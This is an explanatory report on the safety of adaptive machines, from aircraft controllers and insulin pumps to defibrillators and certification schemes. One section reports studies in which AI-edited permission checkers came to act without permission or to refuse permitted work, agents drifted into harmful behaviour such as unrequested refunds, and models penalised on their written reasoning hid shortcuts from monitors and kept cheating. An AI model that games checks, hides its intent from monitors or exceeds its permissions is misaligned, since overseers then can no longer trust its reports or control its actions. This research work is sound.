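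Their method lets the controller estimate errors very quickly but filters the correction before it reaches the control surfaces. Fast adaptation alone makes ordinary adaptive controllers fragile. The filter separates the speed of the estimate from the speed of the response, which addresses the problem in the first proof, where a larger γ always looked better.

Each new aerodynamic model also gives the controller a new reference model, and switching too often can destabilise the aircraft even if every version is stable. The reason lies in a quantity like *V*. Between switches it shrinks at a rate of at least λ, but each switch can multiply it by up to μ. For the shrinking to win, the time between switches has to exceed

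ln(μ)/λ

and the full condition adds a margin. If a switch can quadruple the quantity and it shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per second, the controller must wait at least 2.8 seconds before it accepts another model. This limit restricts how often the system changes rather than how far.

The project also found a conflict between keeping the aircraft steady and learning how it responds. To learn this, the software has to disturb the aircraft, so it adds small movements to the control surfaces. In simulation, a controller that suppressed disturbances too well made the model harder to identify, because a steady aircraft provides little data about its response. A pump that learns its wearer's insulin sensitivity might face the same conflict.

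Snyder and colleagues report that the flights by NASA's Langley Research Center validated the scheme. A safety pilot on the ground handled takeoff and landing, and could disengage the adaptive controller and fly the drone by radio. The flights are good evidence that an aircraft can stay under control while it learns, but one small drone cannot provide an accident rate. The safety pilot also had few other tasks to distract from switching off the controller, a step Adams forgot.

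### A stable controller can still leave the safe range

*Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) compares two adaptive controllers with a fixed one in simulations of an unpowered glider flying at 12.5 times the speed of sound and a height of 40 km. Two of the glider's aerodynamic properties differed by 20% from the designers' values, its pitch control had lost 20% of its effectiveness, and its fins could produce only a limited turning force. Each controller had to increase the angle between the glider and the oncoming air by 4 degrees.

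| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adaptive | Overshot the target, then became unstable |
| Adaptive, with an allowance for the fins' limits | Stayed stable and reached the target |
| Fixed | Stayed stable but never reached the target |

The two adaptive controllers start from the same gains and differ mainly in their reference models. In the better one, the reference model accounts for the limit on the fins and the glider's actual state, so the controller doesn't keep adapting to an error that no gain could remove. This difference gave one adaptive controller the best result of the three and the other the worst. Whether adaptation appears to raise or lower risk therefore depends on which of the two is tested.

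The fixed controller's result may be less cautious than it looks. Such a glider has to stay within a range of heights, because it overheats if it flies too low and the air is too thin for its fins to work if it flies too high. A controller that steadily misses its target angle could take the glider out of that range while keeping it stable.

An aircraft with an adaptive controller can also leave its safe range while the controller adapts. In another simulation, the glider had to stay within 300 metres of its planned path as it descended from 20 km to 17 km, and the researchers simulated damage to it 40 seconds into the run. The glider climbed out of the top of this corridor before the adaptive controller eventually brought it back. A safety filter, a form of runtime assurance that changes the commands to the controller, kept the glider inside the corridor throughout.

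Autenrieb and colleagues' filter also adapts, widening its safety margin when the glider departs from its reference model and narrowing it as the error shrinks. They tested a fixed margin too, which had to suit the worst mismatch and so always held the glider away from its limit. The guarantee requires known bounds on how wrong the model can be. Because the margin moves, the protection depends on the tracking error, which also drives the adaptation.

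### AI agents that revise their own code

In all these aircraft, the adaptation changes numbers within a structure that engineers chose. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a file system or a web service, can change much more of itself. Some agents rewrite their own prompts, keep notes on earlier tasks, build new tools or edit the program that runs them, and each revision builds on the last.

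In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated modification affects safety. They started with correct programs that decide whether an agent may carry out a request, for instance by checking whether a user still has permission to open a file. Language models then edited the programs repeatedly to make them more efficient or easier to maintain. A separate record showed what each program did. A program failed if it acted without permission or refused permitted work, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

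A sensible improvement can become dangerous when the system around it changes. For example, a program checks the user's permission before every action. An edit makes it remember the answer and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited program does less work and passes every test. Later, the service starts letting managers lend their access to assistants. If a manager then loses access, the version number of the assistant's token stays the same, so the edited program keeps opening files for the assistant.

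In the main experiment, three language models produced 72 edit histories. Every program had to pass the full set of tests for four generations, and then the researchers introduced a new dependency of this kind. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs, left unedited as a comparison, also all stayed correct.

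What happened next depended on which tests decided the program that would run. The researchers separately varied the tests for the program that the editor would revise:

| Program to be revised had to pass | Program that ran had to pass | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe on separately written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests | Old tests | 22 | 23 |
| New tests | Old tests | 22 | 23 |
| Old tests | New tests | 0 | 2 |
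| New tests | New tests | 0 | 0 |

Checking the source of the next revision did not improve safety if an old score still determined which program ran. In a further 48 histories, built with existing software for evolving programs, 22 unsafe programs kept running through 100 rounds of editing because of their old scores. In each case, the archive already contained a correct program. When the researchers recalculated the scores under current conditions, the software chose correct programs in all 48 histories, as judged by the original tests.

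Detecting a failure wasn't always enough to restore safety, because the system also needed a safe fallback for when every proposed replacement failed. In that situation, some systems keep the current program, even if it has failed the same tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two editors 42 failed programs each. Both proposed replacements also failed in six cases for one editor and eight for the other. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these 14 cases, while returning to the original program restored it in all of them.

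In these results, only the programs that never changed avoided failure, but the researchers had chosen a change in conditions that the original program could handle. When they tried a change that made every existing program wrong, including the original, the system had to stop until an editor produced a correct version. A program that nobody could revise would have stayed wrong or stayed off. When the system ran full checks, or returned only to earlier programs that passed the current tests, the edited programs ended the core experiment fully correct and cost over 43% less to run, not counting the checks. Because the researchers introduced the changes deliberately, the failure counts don't measure how often such failures happen to agents in use.

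Systems can also change themselves in ways other than rewriting their code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that takes an agent in a harmful direction, and looks for it in changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software before it had a memory of its own earlier work, and 54.4% after it had accumulated one. In another example, a customer service agent whose records link refunds with high ratings starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The rating is a stand-in for good service, as the tracking error is for good control, and in both cases the system can cause harm while correctly following its signal.

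### When adaptation changes what the monitor sees

The gain in an adaptive controller is a number that a limiter can read directly. People who monitor a language model often rely on the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is less direct evidence. Training can change that text as well as the behaviour it describes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would look like a success to anyone monitoring only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting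 Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI applied such a penalty deliberately, and their model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

Both cases happened in training, but an agent that learns during use could do the same if its learning signal depended on what its monitor reported. In the risk formula for monitored systems, *q* is the fraction of dangerous failures that do not produce the condition the monitor checks. It was reasonable to treat *q* as fixed for the aircraft monitors, but in these two cases adaptation raised it. A monitor could therefore detect a smaller share of dangerous failures over time, even if its program had no faults and never changed.

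The X-15 had a milder version of the problem. Its adaptive controller compensated so well for failed electronic components that pilots generally didn't notice the failures. This helped during the flight, but a pilot who can't feel a fault has less reason to turn back.

### Can a limit on the adaptation protect an AI agent?

Projection works because the adaptive law cannot change the limit. This part of the method also works for agents. Engineers can keep the tests, the stored original program and the rule for choosing what runs where the agent has no permission to write. They can also limit the agent's actions instead of its code. If the file service itself checked the manager's permission at every request, an outdated answer in the agent's memory would do no harm, though the extra checks might reduce the savings.

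It is much harder to find an equivalent of the range from 4 to 26 for programs. For the rolling aircraft, engineers can prove that the system stays bounded for all gains within the limits, including untested values. Nobody has a comparable description of the set of safe programs. Tests only sample that set, and a small edit can make a safe program unsafe. Even after the scores in the 48 histories were recalculated, three of the chosen programs acted without permission on separately written tests.

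The drone's waiting time is another idea from control theory that could apply to agents. An agent could be required to run for a set period, or pass a full set of current tests, before revising itself again. This would stop errors from accumulating between checks, but the right wait can't be calculated as the drone's 2.8 seconds was, because no known quantity is sure to shrink while an agent waits.

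The limit has to be updated when conditions change, and this may be the most awkward requirement. A gain limit of 10 no longer protects the aircraft when its control surfaces become three times slower, and the agents' old test scores stopped being a safeguard when the service introduced delegation. In both cases the adapting part had not changed its limit. Somebody else has to notice that the limit is out of date and have the authority to change it. If the agent is given that job because it is the only one watching closely enough, the limit is no longer outside the adaptation's control.

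## Do adaptive systems do better than fixed ones in trials and in service?

Finding out whether an adaptive machine prevents more harm than it causes requires counting the harms with and without the adaptive behaviour in similar conditions. Insulin delivery has the most evidence of this kind, because researchers can randomly assign patients to automated pumps or ordinary care.

### How a pump adjusts insulin

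A glucose sensor is a thin filament under the skin that sends a reading to a pump or phone every few minutes. Doctors usually aim for a glucose level between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and call the share of the day spent in this range "time in range". An ordinary pump delivers insulin at a programmed background rate, plus the doses the wearer requests at meals, regardless of the sensor readings.

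The simplest automated pumps can only stop the background insulin. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review of dangerously low glucose in children and teenagers, describes two designs, one of which sounds an alarm when the glucose reading falls to a set limit. If the wearer ignores the alarm, the pump suspends insulin for up to two hours and then resumes the programmed rate.

The other design, used in the MiniMed 640G, acts on a forecast. The pump suspends insulin if the glucose reading is within 3.9 mmol/L of the wearer's lower limit and the software predicts that it will be within 1.1 mmol/L of that limit in 30 minutes. Suppose the limit is 3.5 mmol/L and the reading is 7. If glucose is falling by 0.1 mmol/L a minute, the forecast is 4, which is below the 4.6 threshold, so the pump stops the insulin. If glucose is falling half as fast, the forecast is 5.5 and the pump keeps delivering insulin.

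A closed-loop pump also raises the background insulin rate when glucose is high, and adjusts it throughout the day. With most current systems, the wearer still has to enter meals.

### Trials of automatic suspension

The systematic review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of automatic suspension, 10 of them randomised, with 1,130 participants and follow-up of two weeks to a year. Device makers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

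ASPIRE In-Home (Bergenstal et al., 2013), one of the larger trials, included 247 people who had low blood sugar at night. Both groups wore a pump and a sensor, but only one group's pumps suspended insulin automatically, so the trial isolates the adaptive behaviour well. Over three months, that group's exposure to night-time lows, measured by their depth and length together, was 37.5% smaller than the control group's. Four people, all in the control group, had a severe low, meaning one that required somebody else's help. Nobody developed ketoacidosis, the dangerous build-up of acid that follows a lack of insulin. The result for severe lows is encouraging but weak, since chance alone would put all four in the control group about one time in 16.

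Rare harms are easier to detect in trials that recruit people prone to them. Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension*, analysed one such trial, SMILE, in patients at high risk of severe lows. Over six months, the control group had 18 severe lows, while the group whose pumps suspended insulin when they predicted a low had three. However, the control group's pumps did not show live sensor readings, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the readings and hearing the alarms, which is the mildest degree of adaptation.

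Suspending insulin involves a trade-off, as in the earlier decision example. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review of the algorithms, reports that Medtronic's threshold design reduced glucose lows but slightly increased the time people spent with high glucose.

### Trials of closed-loop delivery

Closed-loop insulin pumps keep blood glucose in the target range for longer. In two small crossover trials, each participant tried both treatments and so served as their own comparison. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* studied adults whose diabetes was already well controlled. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, adults used each treatment at home for 12 days. Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues (2025) combined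 11 randomised trials with 901 children and adolescents in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, and ten of those trials reported time in range.

| Participants | Comparison | Time in range, comparison | Time in range, closed loop | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 adults | Usual pump | 65.6% | 76.2% | 10.5 points |
| 36 adults | Pump with a sensor | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
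| 786 children and teenagers | Various | – | – | 11.5 points |

A gain of 11.5 percentage points is about two and three-quarter hours a day. The gain was larger at night (19.7 points) than in the daytime (8.5 points), which makes sense because a sleeping person cannot make corrections and a fixed background rate cannot adjust to differences between nights. Time below 3.9 mmol/L fell by only 0.32 points, or about five minutes a day.

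One weakness is that the same glucose sensor both guides the closed loop and supplies the result. If the sensor was inaccurate, the pump could keep the readings in range while the wearer's real glucose stayed outside it. Steiman de Visser and colleagues also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months and does not depend on the sensor. HbA1c fell by 0.41 percentage points, which is a modest improvement but supports the sensor results.

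### Rare harms in the trials

Time in range is a proxy for emergencies, the outcome patients fear most. Steiman de Visser and colleagues conclude that closed-loop delivery improved glucose control "without increasing adverse events", but their figures do not rule out an increase.

The six trials that reported ketoacidosis had seven cases with closed-loop pumps and one with other treatment. The review reports a rate ratio of 2.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 4.42. An interval that narrow would normally need more than 30 events, so eight cannot justify it. A rougher but more informative check uses the share of all participants who had closed-loop pumps, about 58%. If the share was the same in these six trials, chance alone would put at least seven of eight cases in that group about one time in 11. The cases are a reason to keep monitoring ketoacidosis, but not good evidence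 that closed-loop pumps increase it.

The comparison also mixes the effect of automated dosing with the effect of wearing a pump, because in at least one of the six trials the control group injected insulin by hand. An injection has no tube that can come loose overnight, so any extra ketoacidosis may come from wearing a pump of any kind. The 2026 review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* attributes the cases in its trials to failures of the infusion set (the tube and needle that carry the insulin) or to people not using the device as instructed. Automation could still contribute, because a wearer who trusts it might notice a failed tube later.

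Four trials of closed-loop delivery gave a ratio of 1.70 for severe lows, with an interval from 0.63 to 4.60. These data are compatible with closed-loop delivery preventing about a third of severe lows or leading to more than four times as many.

A single trial is even less likely to settle the matter. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, 46 people used a closed loop for 12 weeks, and none had a severe low. Together they contributed about 11.5 person-years, the number of people multiplied by the years each took part. When no events occur in a trial, a rough estimate of the highest plausible rate is three divided by the person-years. Here that is 26 severe lows per 100 person-years, so the trial can't rule out an alarming rate.

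The size of trial that would be needed is easy to estimate. Suppose the usual rate of an emergency is 2 per 100 person-years and a new pump halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers need to see about 65 emergencies across two equal groups. At an average of 1.5 per 100 person-years, that takes

65 / 0.015 ≈ 4,300 person-years.

The 11 trials with young patients lasted 31 weeks on average, so their 901 participants contributed roughly 540.

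Studies of pumps in ordinary use can be much larger than trials, but they usually lack a proper comparison group. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) followed people who had started using a closed-loop pump made by Tandem. Severe lows and ketoacidosis were both less common than in historical data. But those data came from other people at other times, and several of the researchers worked for Tandem. People who choose a new pump and agree to report on it may also look after their diabetes more carefully than average.

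Hospital records cover only people who came to harm. *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* covers ten years at a Norwegian university hospital, where pump failure caused 24 of 276 admissions among people already diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. Three of the 24 involved automated pumps. We can't tell whether three is a high number without knowing how many people in the area wore each kind of pump.

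### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors read below the wearer's real glucose. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States alone. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

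The sensor fault affected automated insulin pumps. ANSM's *Appareils de mesure du glucose en continu* (2025), the French regulator's recall notice, names sensors used with the YpsoPump and its CamAPS FX dosing software. Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* explains that in New Zealand the fault could make the same combination deliver too little insulin while the wearer's glucose rose. It also reports severe cases there, including intensive care admissions with ketoacidosis.

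This was a shared-cause failure in the closed loop, whereas an ordinary pump would have gone on delivering its background insulin.

Its wearer wasn't safe either, though. The FDA describes people with false low readings skipping insulin or eating sugar they did not need, and both can happen with an ordinary pump or with injections. The published totals do not separate these people from users of automated pumps, so they can't show which group had the higher rate of injury. The fault does show that a closed loop removes a step at which somebody might doubt the reading. *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience* quotes a woman who doubted her sensor's warning that she was urgently low. She didn't feel low, so she pricked her finger and found a glucose level of 400 mg/dL (22 mmol/L).

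Glucose sensors can also read too high. Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors in 2024 because they might do so, MedTech Dive reports. In a closed loop, that error could lead to an insulin overdose.

The warning depended on people reacting to automatic messages. On 28 November 2025, New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, told health workers they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in the app (Medsafe (2025), *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*). Early in 2026, health services were contacting about 1,800 users individually because some had apparently not received or understood the warning. Medsafe's Chris James wonders how many people dismiss such an alert without looking at it (McBeth (2026), *Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts*).

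### A false alarm that stops the insulin

In 2026, Tandem Diabetes recalled Tandem Mobi insulin pumps over a problem with their self-monitoring. The pumps check for blockages in the flow of insulin, but some detected blockages that did not exist and suspended delivery until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October.

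These were unneeded interventions (Type 2). The fallback had no time limit, whereas suspension for low glucose ends automatically within two hours. Restarting automatically after a suspected blockage would also be dangerous, because insulin can build up behind a real blockage and arrive all at once when it clears. Ordinary pumps have blockage alarms too, so the recall is stronger evidence against this monitor than against closed-loop dosing. Without the number of pumps in use, nobody can calculate a rate from the 1,248 injuries.

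### When people change what they do

Trial results for an insulin pump depend on the wearers' habits as well as the pump, and automation changes those habits. People with low blood sugar are usually advised to eat about 15 grams of sugar. In *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, ten adults had 52 automatic insulin suspensions that required no sugar. These lasted 41 minutes on average, and the insulin withheld was equivalent to about 7 grams of carbohydrate. Someone who eats the usual amount after a suspension is therefore treating the same low twice, and their blood sugar may rise too high.

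*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report from 2026, describes a child whose closed-loop insulin pump repeatedly cut insulin because of pressure on the sensor. Several times, an adult had to correct the high glucose that followed. The adults gave less insulin by hand but spent more time supervising the system and working out what it was doing.

Trial participants usually have training and staff they can call, which probably makes both problems smaller than in ordinary use. Even so, in the trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues reviewed, the automation was running only 87% of the time on average. The measured gains include the hours when it was off, so they show the effect of giving someone the system rather than the effect of the algorithm while it runs.

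### Defibrillators that wait

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart's rhythm and responds to a dangerously fast heartbeat with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. ICDs save lives among people with badly weakened hearts, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. Doctors long assumed that the devices should respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates.

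MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested this assumption. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups, whose devices waited for different times before treating a fast rhythm:

| Group | 170 to 199 beats a minute | 200 to 249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

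Under the formula for a monitored system's risk, waiting should reduce unneeded interventions but might increase missed failures. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports a hazard ratio of 0.21 for the high-rate group, so unneeded therapy began at about a fifth of the conventional rate.

Patients in the high-rate group, whose devices intervened less, were also more likely to survive. Over an average of 17 months, 16 of the 500 patients in this group died, compared with 34 of the 514 with conventional settings, giving a hazard ratio for death of 0.45. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 50 deaths in the two groups, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.85. In the delayed group the hazard ratio was 0.56, but the interval just included 1, which would mean no effect.

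Unneeded therapy may itself be dangerous. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* explains that a shock can weaken the heart muscle, disturb its rhythm further or lead to blood clots. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. Sicker patients may receive more shocks, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the shocks caused the deaths. MADIT-RIT is better evidence because patients were randomly assigned their device settings.

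Waiting also helps when the device has correctly identified a dangerous rhythm, because many of these rhythms stop by themselves and don't need treatment. With a few more seconds of data, a monitor can distinguish a rhythm that is about to end from one that will kill the patient, which it cannot do if it reacts at once.

Later work supports the finding on unneeded therapy. ADVANCE III compared devices that treated a fast rhythm after 18 of 24 intervals between beats were fast with devices that waited for 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take about 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. In a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute, about 2% of patients a year received unneeded therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the settings (*The Defibrillation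 Conundrum*). The registry had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the trials.

The best setting also depends on what the device can sense. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* looked back at a trial of two types of defibrillator. Among patients whose device sensed one chamber of the heart, a cut-off of 200 beats a minute instead of 170 reduced the share who had inappropriate shocks. It made no difference for devices that sensed two chambers, which gave them more information for telling rhythms apart.

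These trials compare one adaptive setting with another, so they cannot show how much an ICD lowers risk overall. But they are unusually good evidence about the monitor, because patients could hardly change their behaviour in response to a delay they did not notice, and many were so ill that a trial of ordinary size could detect a difference in deaths. Practice changed as a result. *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* records that after MADIT-RIT, doctors in Japan were advised to wait 60 seconds before treating slower rhythms, or only to monitor them.

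### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Since 2014 many American F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can pull the aircraft out of a dive without the pilot. It repeatedly simulates the recovery it would fly, a roll to wings level and then a hard pull-up, and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. The X-62 tests also simulated the fallback in advance.

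Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright. In that time it loses

250 × sin 30° × 1.5 ≈ 188 metres.

It then pulls up at 5 g. One g of this only supports the aircraft's weight, which leaves about 39 m/s² to bend its path into a curve with a radius of 250²/39 ≈ 1,600 metres. Levelling out from 30 degrees on that curve takes another

1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 214 metres.

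The recovery therefore has to start at about 400 metres, plus a safety margin. If the system acted five seconds sooner, it would trigger at about 1,000 metres and interrupt many dives that pilots intended. Like the defibrillators in MADIT-RIT, Auto GCAS waits to avoid needless interventions, but it can calculate how long it can safely wait.

On 5 May 2016 a pilot from an allied country passed out during training in an F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system sensed that a crash was imminent, rolled the aircraft upright and saved the pilot. By about the end of 2020 the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory.

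There was no control group, so counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. A crash would have been almost certain for an unconscious pilot in a steep dive, but less certain for a distracted pilot, who might have looked up in time. Conscious pilots might also come to rely on the system and accept more risk near the ground, in which case some saves would come from dives they would not otherwise have flown.

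A count of saves also leaves out unneeded recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions that test pilots were still testing fixes for problems found in service. A proper comparison would use the number of F-16s that hit the ground per 100,000 flying hours, with and without the system, and would also count unneeded activations.

The case for Auto GCAS is still strong, because an unneeded activation probably does little harm. It usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, and the pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes. If an unneeded activation did a thousandth of the harm of losing an aircraft, ten saves would offset 10,000 unneeded activations.

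### Designs that drop out of the record

People tend to publish what worked. Suppose 20 teams build closed-loop pumps that on average make no difference to time in range, and their results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If only the five teams with the best results publish, readers will see an average gain of about 6 points.

The published trials show some signs of such selection. Steiman de Visser and colleagues found that the results for time in range were lopsided in the way that missing unfavourable trials would produce. However, small trials can also differ from large ones for reasons other than selection, and the HbA1c results did not have this pattern. Selection alone probably can't explain gains of around 10 points in trials by many separate groups, but it may have enlarged those gains.

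Developers also change their designs before formal testing. The 36 adults in the 12-day crossover trial used a version of the researchers' earlier dosing algorithm that the team had made less aggressive to emphasise safety. That is good engineering, and it means that trials mostly compare ordinary pumps with automated designs that have already been corrected several times. The results are weaker evidence about new designs that have not yet been corrected.

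Harm can also go unreported. Britain's medicines regulator has warned that problems with glucose sensors and insulin pumps may be under-reported, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Problems with diabetes monitoring devices are potentially being underreported, says MHRA*. In France, the manufacturer Medtrum was running a trial to confirm that its closed-loop pump was safe and effective. The French regulator, ANSM, stopped recruitment in June 2025 because of failures in reporting and managing adverse events, and demanded a complete analysis of those events. ANSM's *Capteur TouchCare MD3658 (Medtrum)* (2026) reports that some of the incidents had led to severely high blood sugar, severely low blood sugar and ketoacidosis, linked to differences between the sensor's readings and finger-prick tests. ANSM ended the trial and suspended the sensor, which only about 130 people in France were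 using.

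## Can an adaptive system be verified and approved?

A regulator approves a machine on the evidence its maker presents at the time. If the machine can change its behaviour later, the evidence has to cover those changes too. The maker can check every possible change before approval, or build the machine to check each change before making it. Only experience in use can settle the doubts that remain.

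### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe if neither the new configuration nor the switch to it leads to a hazard.

They sort adaptations by their effect on safety and on the safety case:

| Type | Can it affect safety-critical functions? | When does someone or something show that each option is safe? | Does the safety case change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Not needed, but the maker must show that the adaptation cannot interfere | No |
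| I | Yes | Before use, for the whole operating envelope | No |
| II | Yes | Before use, but only for stated conditions | Yes, it records the conditions that must now hold |
| III | Yes | In use, by the machine itself | Yes, it gains new evidence with each change |

In Diemert and Weber's Type 0 example, a water heater has a separate device that measures the temperature of the outflowing water. If the temperature exceeds the 90 °C limit, the device shuts the valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The maker has to show that this device is reliable and that the adaptation cannot affect it. Diemert and Weber say they would probably recommend this design for a real water heater.

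The **Type I** version of the heater chooses among ten settings that engineers checked beforehand. A Type I system can also have infinitely many settings, such as a continuous range of gains, if engineers can prove that the whole range is safe. The heater may use machine learning to choose a setting, since a bad choice would only make it slow. Diemert and Weber's criterion is therefore whether learning can produce a configuration that nobody has checked, not whether the system learns.

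**Type II.** Each of the ten settings is safe only for certain water flows and temperatures. The heater starts with a cautious setting that suits almost any supply. In a northern town, it may switch to a more aggressive setting if measurements over a long period show that the incoming water always flows fast and is below 2 °C. If the flow later halves, each extra kilowatt warms the water twice as much, and the aggressive setting may overshoot the target temperature. The maker must therefore show either that the heater stays safe when the conditions for its current setting no longer hold, or that such a change is very unlikely.

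In the **Type III** heater, a neural network controls the heating, and the managing part can redesign the network. The heater tests each new network in a set of simulations before installing it. After installation, it tracks how long the water stays above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. More than 60 seconds above that temperature in an hour triggers a reset. The safety case has to show that the tests are suitable, that the heater rejects networks that fail them, and that it responds to the warning signs.

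The more networks a system tests, the more likely it is to approve a bad one. A network that overheats the water in 1% of situations has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen simulations. That might be acceptable for a single approval, but a heater that tested a new network this bad every night would install about 18 of them in a year. The simulations may also differ from reality. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until tests on a physical version exposed the limits of the hardware.

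### Finding hazards in the part that adapts

A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards, and methods for compiling that list often leave out the managing part. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, reviewed earlier methods for adaptive systems and found that all but one assumed the managing part would carry out its adaptations faithfully. They extended a method by Nancy Leveson known as STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control instead of looking only for broken parts. It has four steps:

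1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to send it, not to send it, to send it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise.

In the extended version, the drawing also shows the steps that monitor, analyse, plan and execute an adaptation as controllers that can make mistakes. Engineers then classify each adaptation and ask some further questions that depend on its type. For Type 0, they ask whether the monitoring could interfere, for instance by requesting data so often that a critical program runs out of processor time. For Type I, they ask whether the stored list of approved options could become corrupted. For Type II, they ask whether information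 about the conditions could be late or wrong, and for Type III, they ask whether the system could switch to a safe configuration too late.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems:

| System | Type | Hazards | Dangerous commands | Scenarios | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless security sensors | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

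Most of the dangerous commands would be hard to find by examining only the managed part. In one scenario, radio interference cuts off some of the security sensors. The planner finds no configuration that satisfies all of the network's conflicting goals, so it changes nothing. A break-in then goes unreported even though no component has failed.

The results show that engineers can apply the method, but not that it finds every important hazard. Diemert and Weber wrote out only one or two scenarios for each dangerous command, because so many combinations are possible. They did not test whether other analysts would produce the same list, or whether ordinary STPA would have done as well.

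### Certificates with conditions

The conditional certificates that Schneider and colleagues describe suit Type II adaptations, because engineers prepare every guarantee in advance. Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument for all these guarantees by hand, as they would for an ordinary certificate.

In their example of a baler that controls the tractor pulling it, the baler's maker takes responsibility for the combination. The hazards include unexpected acceleration and steering. The maker deals with causes inside the baler in the usual way, and turns possible causes inside the tractor into demands on the tractor. An invented set of guarantees might look like this:

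| What the tractor can guarantee at the moment | What the baler may do |
|---|---|
| No unexpected acceleration or steering | Steer, and drive at up to 15 km/h |
| No unexpected acceleration | Control the speed only, up to 8 km/h |
| Neither | Leave the driving to the farmer |

If a steering sensor fails, the tractor withdraws one guarantee and the baler moves to the second row. Nobody has to approve the combination again, because the experts have already approved all three rows. The certificate offers no protection if the tractor wrongly reports that a condition holds.

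### Checking a change before it takes effect

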